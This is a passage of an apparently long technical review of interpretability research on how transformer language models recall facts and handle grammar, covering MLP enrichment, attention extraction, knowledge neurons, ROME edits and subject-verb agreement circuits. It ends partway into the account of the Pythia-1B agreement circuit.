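Causal tracing finds positions and layers that matter, but it leaves open what information they contain. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. They describe recall as follows:

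1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention moves information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. Later attention heads use this information to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

For the first step, Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at the last subject token by the unembedding matrix and looked at the 50 top-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. In GPT-2 XL, it was much lower for the embeddings of the subject's tokens, at 19 per cent for the best token and 4 per cent for their average.

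To find out which layers add these words, Geva and colleagues set either the MLP or the attention outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the share in layer 40 by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for attention outputs. This is strong evidence that the early MLP layers enrich the subject, although zero ablation may also damage the vector in ways unrelated to facts.

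The measure also counts related words even if they are not true of the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So the enriched vector seems to contain loose associations, some of them wrong.

For the second step, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to chosen positions in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J. They did this by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the layers where this mattered most were earlier. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject does.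 This also held when they changed the order of subject and relation in the prompt.

For the third step, they multiplied each attention layer's output at the last token by the unembedding matrix. If the top-scoring word was the model's final answer, they counted this as an extraction. At least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL extracted the answer for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, while at least one MLP layer did so for 31.3 per cent. Restricting what the last token could attend to lowered the rate for attention:

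| What the last token can attend to | Prompts with an extraction by attention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% |
| Only the last subject token and itself | 44.4% |
| Only the subject's tokens | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject's tokens | 30.2% |

The heads do more than copy the highest-ranked word in the subject's vector. When an extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector, and the attention layer moved it to first place. For instance, the heads may extract "Seattle" from the vector at "Needle" even though hundreds of other words score higher there.

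This measure makes the division of labour look sharper than it is. It counts a layer only if the layer's top word is exactly the final answer, so it misses contributions spread over several layers. The 30.2 per cent in the last row also shows that attention often produces the right answer without reading directly from the subject's position. Information about the subject could have reached other positions earlier, or the relation alone could suggest a common answer. For example, a model that always outputs "English" for a person's native language will often be right.

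Some heads also store facts. For 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose output-value circuit maps one of the subject's tokens to ten top-scoring words that include the answer. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads had such mappings. This analysis is only an approximation, because it feeds the head a plain token embedding instead of the enriched vector that the head normally receives. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that attention weights can store associations.

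### How early MLP layers look up a name

The enrichment step is hardest for people's names, because the parts of a name mean little separately. "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" are basketball players, but "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" need not be. Recognising the combination requires a non-linear function, as with "Nobel" and "Peace".

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They found that in layers 0 and 1, attention copies the earlier parts of the name to its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined tokens into a vector that represents the sport. Finally, a head in layer 16 attends from the end of the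 prompt to the name and writes the sport into the residual stream.

They tested each part by replacing it with something simpler. First, they multiplied the head's output-value circuit by the unembedding vectors of the three sports, which turned it into a linear classifier. Applied to the name's last token, this classifier was right for 98 per cent of the athletes at layer 16 and about 90 per cent at layer 6.

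They then removed all the text before the name and replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. Accuracy at layer 6 was still 85 per cent, and including more MLP layers raised it to 94 per cent. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The sport is hard to read from the stream at the start of layer 2, and after that only the MLP layers can add it. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence of an MLP lookup than the traces, though only for one kind of fact.

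Explaining how the MLP layers perform the lookup proved much harder. The Google DeepMind team first considered the possibility that single neurons each recognise some combinations of first name and surname, as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example recognises two words. Three results counted against it:

- Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers clearly harmed the model's predictions, so the layers build on each other's results instead of working in parallel.
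- If a neuron recognised "Michael Jordan", it should matter for every fact about him. Across nine facts about Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
- The neurons that most directly affect the head in layer 16 did only a small part of the recognition themselves.

For the last result, the researchers took a neuron's activation for the full name, subtracted its activation when only the first name was right and its activation when only the surname was right, and added back its activation when neither was. A neuron that fires only for the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that adds the two parts scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The typical neuron's own non-linear function accounted for about 23 per cent of its score. The rest was already present in its input, because earlier layers had partly combined the names.

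Their other hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique pattern and later layers look up the patterns. If the early layers only scrambled, one couldn't read the sport from their outputs. But a classifier trained to identify the sport from the residual stream improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The MLP layers also wrote larger vectors for known names than for unknown ones, which would not be expected if they only scrambled their input. A mixture of scrambling and lookup remains possible, but the researchers found no good way to test it.

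One readable neuron, in layer 5, fires more for baseball players than for other athletes. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowers the typical probability of the right answer from about 85 to 75 per cent. The neuron therefore helps, but the model is still mostly right without it. It also fires on the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

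The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. They may have failed partly because no rule connects athletes' names to their sports. The layers therefore have to store a long list of unrelated pairs, and nothing in training favors arranging it in a way that people can read. But 1,500 athletes is also a small number compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in these five layers, so the researchers might have found more structure with a larger set of facts.

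### Several contributions to one answer

The three-step account suggests that the relation acts like a search query that picks one attribute out of the subject's vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less orderly process. They multiplied the output of each component in Pythia 2.8B by the unembedding matrix to see which words' scores it directly raised. Since a head's output is a sum over positions, they could also separate the part that came from the subject from the part that came from the relation.

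In "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read almost entirely from the subject ("The Colosseum") and write its attributes, whether or not they fit the relation ("is in the country of"). One such head raises the score of "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read almost entirely from the relation and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. A third group does both. The MLP layers at the last token also raise the scores of many words that fit the relation, though this is only part of what they do there.

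The right answer gets the highest score because it is the only word that contributions from both the subject and the relation raise. Suppose the contributions from the subject add 2 to the score of "Italy" and 2.5 to "Rome", and those from the relation add 2 to "Italy" and 2.5 to "Spain". "Italy" totals 4 and the others 2.5 each, even though neither set of contributions raises "Italy" the most.

Measuring the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" would mostly miss the relation's contributions. Chughtai and colleagues criticise the Mary and John circuit for missing contributions in the same way.

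This account is more compatible with the three-step account than it first seems. The heads that read from the subject still need a vector that MLP layers have enriched, and the relation sometimes influences how strongly they attend to the subject. But the selection seems less precise than a database query, because irrelevant attributes also reach the last token. The correct answer usually still scores highest once all the contributions are added. The evidence comes from a small, hand-written set of facts, and Chughtai and colleagues counted the model as correct whenever the answer was among its ten top-scoring words.

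### Turning a country into its capital

For some relations, an MLP layer can act at the end of the prompt and apply the same operation to every subject. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied models with between 124 million and 176 billion parameters on tasks such as naming capitals, capitalising words and forming the past tense. In many cases, an important part of the computation was adding a vector, usually one that an MLP layer had written. For example, the same vector takes "Poland" to "Warsaw" and "China" to "Beijing".

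Such a step doesn't need a separate entry for each country, but it works only if the model already represents countries and capitals in a parallel way, so that the difference between "Warsaw" and "Poland" is roughly the difference between "Beijing" and "China". It couldn't assign sports to athletes, since no single vector would lead to baseball for some names and basketball for others.

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) examined how attention and MLP layers divide this work. Their main experiment used GPT-2 small and 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, move the country's name to the last token. At that token, "France" becomes prominent in layer 9, and "Paris" overtakes it in layer 10. The head in layer 9 can also convert some countries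 into their capitals on its own, through its output-value circuit.

To describe the MLP layers' role, Lv and colleagues approximated each layer's output as a weighted sum of what it had received, plus a constant vector:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h') \approx b + \sum_i w_i\, a_i + w_r\, h.$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of head $i$ in the same block, $h$ is the residual stream before the block, and $h'$ is the stream after attention. A positive $w_i$ means that the MLP layer amplifies a head's output, and a negative one means that it cancels part of it. In layer 9, the head that carries the country's name has a weight of 0.08 and another head has a weight of −0.64. After the MLP layer, the stream contains 1.08 times the first head's output and 0.36 times the second's. The amplification is slight, so the first head stands out mainly because the MLP layer suppresses some of the others.

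The constant vector $b$ pushes the stream towards the capital. It is the same for every country, so it can't contain "Paris", and its effect depends on the "France" that attention has already added to the stream, much like the vector that Merullo and colleagues describe. Since every prompt in this experiment asks for a capital, the method can't separate a "capital of" step from anything else the layer always adds to such prompts.

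Lv and colleagues also found that the final layer lowers the score of the correct answer in favour of common words, perhaps because training penalises confident mistakes heavily. This happened in every model they tested, up to Llama-2 with seven billion parameters.

In these experiments, the model first moves the country's name to the end of the prompt, then converts it to the name of the capital. For the Space Needle, the model seems to look up the answer before moving it. One model can use both orders, and converting late may be unusually easy for capitals because they relate to countries in a regular way.

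A prompt can also leave the relation unstated, as in "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie →". Huang and colleagues showed mathematically how attention can identify the relation in a one-layer transformer with their fact-storing MLP layer. The model has to output the relation first and then the answer. For each subject and answer that a relation connects, the MLP layer adds their two attention weights and squares the sum. It then totals these squares for each relation.

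If the four names in the examples each get a weight of 0.2, "nationality" scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, but so does a relation that connects Einstein to England and Newton to Germany. If attention instead gives 0.3 to each name in the first example and 0.1 to each in the second, "nationality" scores 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40, while the other relation still scores 0.32. Training produced this kind of attention pattern, often from only eight sequences. The model is very small and its training data included the correct relation, so this result shows what attention could learn to do with stored facts. Large models may do it differently.

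### What the heads alone would explain

An account of the Space Needle prompt that named only attention heads would still include the heads that combine the parts of the name, those that carry the relation to "of", and those that read from "Needle" and write "Seattle". It might also include a few heads that store the association in their own weights. This could be most of what one needs to explain why the model answers with the city rather than the architect.

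But an account of heads alone wouldn't explain why the vector at "Needle" contains anything about Seattle. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers, before the enrichment was complete, the extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent. The heads were unchanged but had less to extract. Such an account would also omit the MLP layers that raise the scores of all cities at the last token, or that turn a country into its capital there.

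How much it would omit may depend on the model. Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2019 and 2023. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in newer Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the last subject token.

ROME can edit GPT-2 XL to output that the Space Needle is in Paris by changing one matrix in one MLP layer, without changing the weights of any attention head. A diagram that shows only the heads could look the same before and after the edit, even though the model's answer is different.

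## How good is the evidence that facts are stored in MLP layers?

There is strong evidence that MLP layers help language models to recall facts, but weaker evidence that they store them. Researchers disagree about how much weaker. Garcia and colleagues write that studies which probe and edit models provide "strong empirical evidence" of storage in MLP layers, while Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call the idea "at best, an oversimplification". One reason for the disagreement is that people use the same experiments to support four different claims:

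| Claim about an MLP layer | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It affects recall | Changing its output changes the answer's probability more than similar changes elsewhere do |
| Recall needs it | Removing its output destroys the answer but not the model's other abilities, and no other component can supply the answer |
| Researchers can edit it | Changing its weights changes the answer in many wordings and leaves other facts alone |
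| It stores the fact | Its weights link the subject to the answer, and its input doesn't already contain the answer |

A layer can meet the first three conditions without storing any facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer in which each subject's embedding contains the answers and a very small MLP layer only decodes them. In a simplified version, the embedding of "France" has a 1 in the coordinates for "Paris" and "French". The MLP layer has one ReLU neuron per possible answer. Each neuron takes its answer's coordinate, adds 1 if the prompt asks for that kind of answer, and subtracts 1.

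For "The capital of France is", the neuron for "Paris" gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The neuron for "French" gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the one for "Rome" gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Without the layer, the model couldn't choose between "Paris" and "French", so the layer affects recall and is necessary for it. One could also edit the layer by adding a neuron that responds to "France" and writes "Rome", even though nothing in the layer's original weights connects France with Paris.

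### Knowledge neurons

The boldest version of the storage claim is that a fact sits in a handful of neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. It has 36,864 MLP neurons. For each of 27,738 facts, they proceeded as follows:

1. Write several prompts that express the fact with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank.
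2. For each prompt, score every MLP neuron at the blank by how much it contributes to the probability of the right answer.
3. Keep the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the best one, and then only those that most of the prompts share.

If $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the activation is $w$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha .$$

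This procedure left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. A probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 or rise to about 0.79. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being very active changed the probability by about 1 per cent in both tests.

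The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks. The exact value of the integral is $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, which is the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero. Dai and colleagues therefore selected neurons for the same effect they then reported. Doubling the activations is a better test, because the score doesn't measure what happens above the normal activation.

They also ran the model on text from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the text mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 when it mentioned only the subject, with a random word hidden. But these neurons are mostly in the last layers, and the search for them looked only at the blank, so they might fire whenever the model is about to write "Dublin", whatever the reason. Some examples count against this. The two neurons for Ireland's capital were very active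 on sentences that call Dublin the capital and much less active on a sentence that calls it an iconic destination. But these are the most extreme examples for each fact, and the neurons could be responding to the word "capital".

Rewriting the output vectors of the knowledge neurons made the model give a new answer in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none for random neurons. So these few neurons influence the answer but usually don't determine it. The search scored only MLP neurons, so it doesn't show whether attention heads would have done as well.

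### The same method finds grammar

Niu and colleagues applied the procedure to grammar. Their main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", where BERT has to fill in the word before the noun. The procedure found one neuron for "these" and "those", and another for most cases of "this" and "that". Both neurons are in late layers, where the procedure also finds the neurons for facts.

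Suppressing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, as well as words that the search had not used, such as "two", "both" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually comes before plural nouns but isn't grammatically plural, since "scattered rioting" is good English. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

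The effect was also too small to change most answers. In the test with the largest effect, the suppression lowered BERT's accuracy from 100 to 94.8 per cent. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

The examples for ROME are more striking because ROME almost always succeeds on the original prompt. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The usual tests don't detect the second problem because their paraphrases keep the exact wording of the subject.

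Niu and colleagues argue from this that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. They mean that the weights make some words likely after others, and that this only sometimes matches a fact. The results support part of this claim, because someone who believed that the capital of Canada is Rome would also say that Rome is the capital of Canada, and the edited model doesn't.

However, this doesn't show that the original fact is stored somewhere else. An MLP memory is a one-way lookup, with "Canada" as the key and "Ottawa" as the value. A question that starts from "Rome" uses a different key, so we should expect the model to get the reverse question wrong even if the layer stores the fact. Similarly, unedited models trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". Whether a one-way association counts as knowledge depends on how we define "knowledge", and we don't need to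 settle that to explain the model's behaviour.

The grammar results are also compatible with storage, because a layer can hold both grammatical patterns and facts. The failure to overturn BERT's choices counts against the idea that two to five neurons hold a fact, but it is weak evidence about whole layers. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) points out that if a model spreads its features over many neurons, its weights can still store associations between directions in activation space. Suppressing a few neurons would then remove only a small part of each association.

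### Tracing barely predicts where edits work

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, edits to that layer should work best. Peter Hase and three co-authors tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at one layer at a time, trying layer 6 and eight others of the model's 28. For each edit, they measured the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the maximum possible rise.

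In GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default layer, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent. For many facts, tracing also identified layers outside the range that editors normally use, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

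One reason for the weak relationship is that ROME works at almost every layer. Its average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict. The high figure for the choice of layer probably mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the relationship was also weak when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variance in editing success, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

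Tracing may not show where facts are stored, because it measures where the model's vectors carry information about the answer, and other layers may have supplied that information. Restoring several layers at a time also makes the result less precise.

Another possibility is that tracing correctly locates the stored fact and edits work by overriding it. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the score of "Seattle". An edit that makes one layer add 8 to the score of "Paris" will change the answer, whether or not that layer was one of the five. ROME is well suited to this because it searches for any output vector that produces the new answer. Even an edit meant to erase the fact need not change the layers that store it, since it can make "Seattle" unlikely by having another layer lower its score.

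Some independent evidence suggests that old facts can remain in a model after it learns new ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote facts into a model one after another by training on repeated statements. When the model could no longer answer questions about an earlier fact, a plain statement of that fact still kept about 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained when the fact was written. About the same proportion of wrong answers gave the newest fact instead.

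Hase and colleagues favour the view that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing is used to find where the vectors carry a fact, and editing to find where an intervention best changes the answer. This seems largely right, but it weakens the evidence for the storage claim. It means the success of ROME can't confirm what tracing suggests about storage, although researchers have often treated it as confirmation.

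Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can be misleading. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used a standard method to pick the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish true from false answers. Adding a simple correction to those heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads helped much less. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

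But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 single heads and found five where editing that head alone was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. The experiment concerned attention heads and truthfulness, so it isn't direct evidence about facts in MLP layers, but it shows that an edit needs to be compared with an equally well-optimised edit somewhere else. ROME's high success in nearly every layer of GPT-J provides such a control, and it suggests that success in one layer is weak evidence that a fact is stored there.

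*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model recalled 90.0 per cent of new facts when the researchers wrote them only into MLP weights, and 94.6 per cent when they could change every matrix. MLP layers can clearly store new facts, but this result doesn't show where pretraining put the old ones.

### Is Qwen an exception?

Most of the evidence that early MLP layers store facts came from GPT-style models until Choe, Cho and colleagues published *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* The study compared 17 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters, from the GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families and from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Each experiment used 100 prompts that the model completed correctly, taken from CounterFact, the dataset of facts that came with ROME.

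Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed the familiar pattern of large effects in early MLP layers at the last subject token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention outputs had a larger effect. The same was true of a DeepSeek model, but it is hardly an independent example because DeepSeek made it by further training a Qwen model.

Choe and colleagues then repeated Meng and colleagues' second test, restoring the subject's vector while keeping either the attention or the MLP outputs noisy in the layers where the effect had been most concentrated. The table shows how much of the recovered probability this removed:

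| Model | Attention kept noisy | MLP layers kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |

On this test, Qwen looks almost the same as LLaMA, and both depend on MLP layers even more than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates attention, because information can reach the same position through other heads when one route is blocked. They therefore ran a version of Geva and colleagues' enrichment test as a third experiment, setting the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero at a time. Removing early attention in Qwen substantially lowered the share of top-scoring words that were related to the subject. They take this as confirmation that Qwen's attention layers store facts.

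A simpler explanation fits all three results. Early attention might assemble the subject's name, as it does for athletes in Pythia 2.8B, and the MLP layers might then look up the fact. Restoring the attention output at "Needle" would give the later MLP layers the complete name they need for the lookup. Once the restored vector contains the name, keeping attention noisy would do little harm, while keeping the MLP layers noisy would block the lookup. Removing attention would also prevent the lookup, because the MLP layers wouldn't receive the complete name. Attention and MLP layers have much the same roles in the small models that Nguyen and colleagues trained.

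One result from Choe and colleagues counts against this explanation. They repeated the tracing with 100 prompts whose subject is a single token, which leaves no parts to assemble, and early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen than in GPT-style models. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation. But an attention head can also attend to its own position and copy the token there, so restoring its output would bring back a clean copy of the name even if the head stores nothing about the subject. To tell whether a head stores facts or only copies the name, one could check whether its output favours the right answer before any MLP layer has processed it.

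The split between families isn't very clean either. In the third experiment, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention, unlike the larger LLaMA-3.1-8B. Choe and colleagues also found a clear effect when they restored early attention in GPT-2 Large. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave inconsistent results. None of MLP width, number of heads, attention type or vocabulary size explained which models showed which pattern.

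*Too Late to Recall* (2025) suggests that the difference between Qwen and other models may be one of degree. It found that early MLP and attention layers matter at the subject's tokens in every language model tested. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of Qwen that also accepts images, uses these layers too, along with later ones at the end of the prompt. This supports Choe and colleagues' finding that early attention matters, but not their claim that Qwen works differently from other models.

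### Tests that come closer to storage

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) set a higher standard than most earlier studies. They searched the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that would meet three conditions: removing the set destroys one fact, copying its activations into a prompt without the subject's name restores the fact, and neither step affects anything else. They ran a separate search for each way of asking about the fact, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a true-or-false statement.

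A different set of components mattered for each way of asking about a fact. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set lowered accuracy on the fact and type of question it was found for by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the type. It changed accuracy on other facts, or on the same fact asked differently, by at most 8 per cent. So a component that seems necessary for "What is the official language of Brazil?" may be unnecessary for the same question with four answer options. The components also mattered less when the model reasoned step by step before answering. For the locations of landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, removing them lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent on direct answers but by 12 to 30 per cent with reasoning.

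This makes it doubtful that each fact has one location. However, Elhelo and colleagues trained their search to find sets of neurons and heads that affect answers to only one type of question, and a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons may contain many such sets. Their evidence from training is independent of this search. They looked at facts that OLMo-3-7B could already give in answer to one type of question and should by then have been able to give in answer to another. In 47.9 per cent of these cases, it couldn't answer the second type. Because the sets mix MLP neurons with attention heads, the results don't favour either kind of component as the store.

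The most direct test of storage is to replace an MLP layer with one that contains different facts and see whether the answers change accordingly. Dugan and colleagues did this with synthetic facts, and over 99 per cent of the answers matched the facts in the new layer. To get this result, they had to modify the transformer by removing the residual connections and fixing the matrices that determine what attention copies, so attention could store little itself. The experiment shows that a transformer can use an MLP layer as its store, but not that ordinary training leads to this.

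### What the evidence supports for each claim

It is well established that MLP layers affect factual recall. Researchers have found this effect with several methods and in several model families, and by one of Choe and colleagues' tests, even Qwen depends heavily on its MLP layers.

There is good evidence that, at least in GPT-style models, recalling a fact requires groups of early and middle MLP layers at the subject's position. The evidence that recall requires a particular layer or a few neurons is weak. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL, suppressing BERT's plural neuron rarely changed the model's choice, and the components a model needs can depend on how the question is asked.

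Editing MLP layers can change the facts a model states, and researchers have repeated this in several models. The edited fact is narrower than what we would normally call a fact, because it depends on how the subject is worded and doesn't carry over when the statement is reversed. Edits also succeed in layers that causal tracing doesn't identify, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the original fact was stored.

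The strongest evidence for storage is therefore the case of athletes in Pythia 2.8B, where only the early MLP layers could have added the athlete's sport to the vector. The embeddings probably don't store the sport, because many people share each part of a name. For a single-token subject like "France", the embedding could hold much of the information, and the MLP layers might only decode it. It is reasonable to conclude that MLP layers store much of a model's information about people whose names span several tokens, probably spread over several layers. The evidence doesn't justify saying that a particular fact is in a particular layer, or that attention and embeddings store no facts.

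## Which components handle grammar, and does meaning use different ones?

Language models use both attention heads and MLP layers for grammar, and both for meaning. Researchers have traced subject-verb agreement in more detail than any other piece of grammar. When the subject is plural, MLP neurons strengthen this information, an attention head copies it, and other MLP neurons use it to choose the verb form. Agreement therefore doesn't fit the slogan "attention for syntax, MLP layers for semantics", which seems plausible because heads connect words with each other and MLP layers help to recall facts.

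A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. The model predicts the next word at "cabinet", so the information that the subject is plural has to get there from "keys". Only attention can move information between positions, so any explanation of agreement has to include at least one head. MLP layers may still handle other parts of the computation.

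### Heads that carry grammatical number

The idea that attention handles grammar goes back at least to Clark and colleagues (2019), who identified heads in BERT that are sensitive to syntax. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) cites this work as evidence that some heads specialise, though imperfectly, in particular grammatical relations. For example, a head might attend from each verb to its object. Researchers have to intervene on such a head to find out whether the model uses it.

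Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied subject-verb agreement in Google's Gemma-2B. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one sentence to the other. In both English and Spanish, head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect on the choice between singular and plural verb forms, such as "has" and "have".

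The head's outputs varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction using only English sentences, then added it to the head's output while the model processed Spanish ones. The model switched from singular to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect, and the model's top predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same. This is good causal evidence that the head writes grammatical number in a form that both languages use. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar heads in two other Gemma models, although in one the same intervention reversed the model's choice of verb only for plural subjects.

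Looking at attention patterns alone would probably not have identified the head in layer 13. It attends broadly to the context, while a less important head in layer 17 attends to the subject noun. Some words between the subject and the verb had already received information about the subject in earlier layers, so the layer 13 head can collect the subject's number from several places.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five families of models. Each prompt gave a verb and a pronoun, and the model had to supply the matching verb form. Within a model, the heads that mattered in one language tended to matter in others, especially among languages where the verb changes with the subject, as in Spanish. In English the verb changes only in the third person singular ("she speaks"), and in those cases the heads that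 mattered were more similar to the ones that mattered in languages like Spanish.

Heads that were important in two languages also distributed their attention similarly, with an average similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Gidi and colleagues described each head by only three numbers: its attention to the pronoun, to the verb and to everything else. In languages that conjugate verbs, "everything else" received nearly 70 per cent of the attention on average.

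More importantly, Gidi and colleagues patched only heads. They would have found a list of important heads even if MLP layers did most of the grammatical processing, so their results can't support the claim that attention heads rather than MLP layers handle grammar. They acknowledge that MLP layers may read, transform or amplify the information the heads carry.

### Neurons that choose the verb form

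Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the MLP layers contribute more directly to the choice of verb than the heads do. They multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix to measure how much it raised the right verb's score relative to the wrong one's. Some of the difference came from attention in layers 13 and 17, but most came from MLP layers 13 to 16. The MLP in layer 13, which runs just after the important head, contributed the most, and a single neuron accounted for the largest share of its contribution.

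Gemma's gated MLP layers allow one neuron to handle both verb forms. Suppose the head writes +2 for a plural subject and −2 for a singular one, and the neuron's gate outputs 1 both times. The neuron's activation is then +2 or −2. If its output vector raises "are" by 1 and lowers "is" by 1 for each unit of activation, a plural subject puts "are" ahead by 4 and a singular one puts "is" ahead by 4. The neuron in layer 13 behaves this way, promoting "are" and "were" when its activation is positive and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative.

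Swapping the head's output also changes the output of these neurons, so the patching result includes their contribution as well as the head's. The same problem arose when Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from models with MLP layers.

Researchers had linked agreement to individual neurons before anyone found this circuit. Ferrando and Costa-jussà cite several causal studies that provide evidence for agreement neurons, including Finlayson and colleagues (2021). They also cite Mueller and colleagues (2022), who changed neuron activations in multilingual models and found that many of the neurons that affect agreement are the same in different languages. A single neuron may still have little influence on the final choice, as Niu and colleagues found when they tested a plural neuron in BERT.

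### How Pythia-1B gets from "keys" to "are"

The most detailed account of agreement so far includes both heads and neurons. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0 to 15, and 8,192 neurons in each. They use "The keys to the cabinet" as an illustration, while their test sentences have people as subjects, as in "The guard near the doctors". Their circuit consists of 18 neurons and one head:

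1. At "keys", ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 amplify the information that the noun is plural. One neuron in layer 9, for example, has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that aren't nouns.
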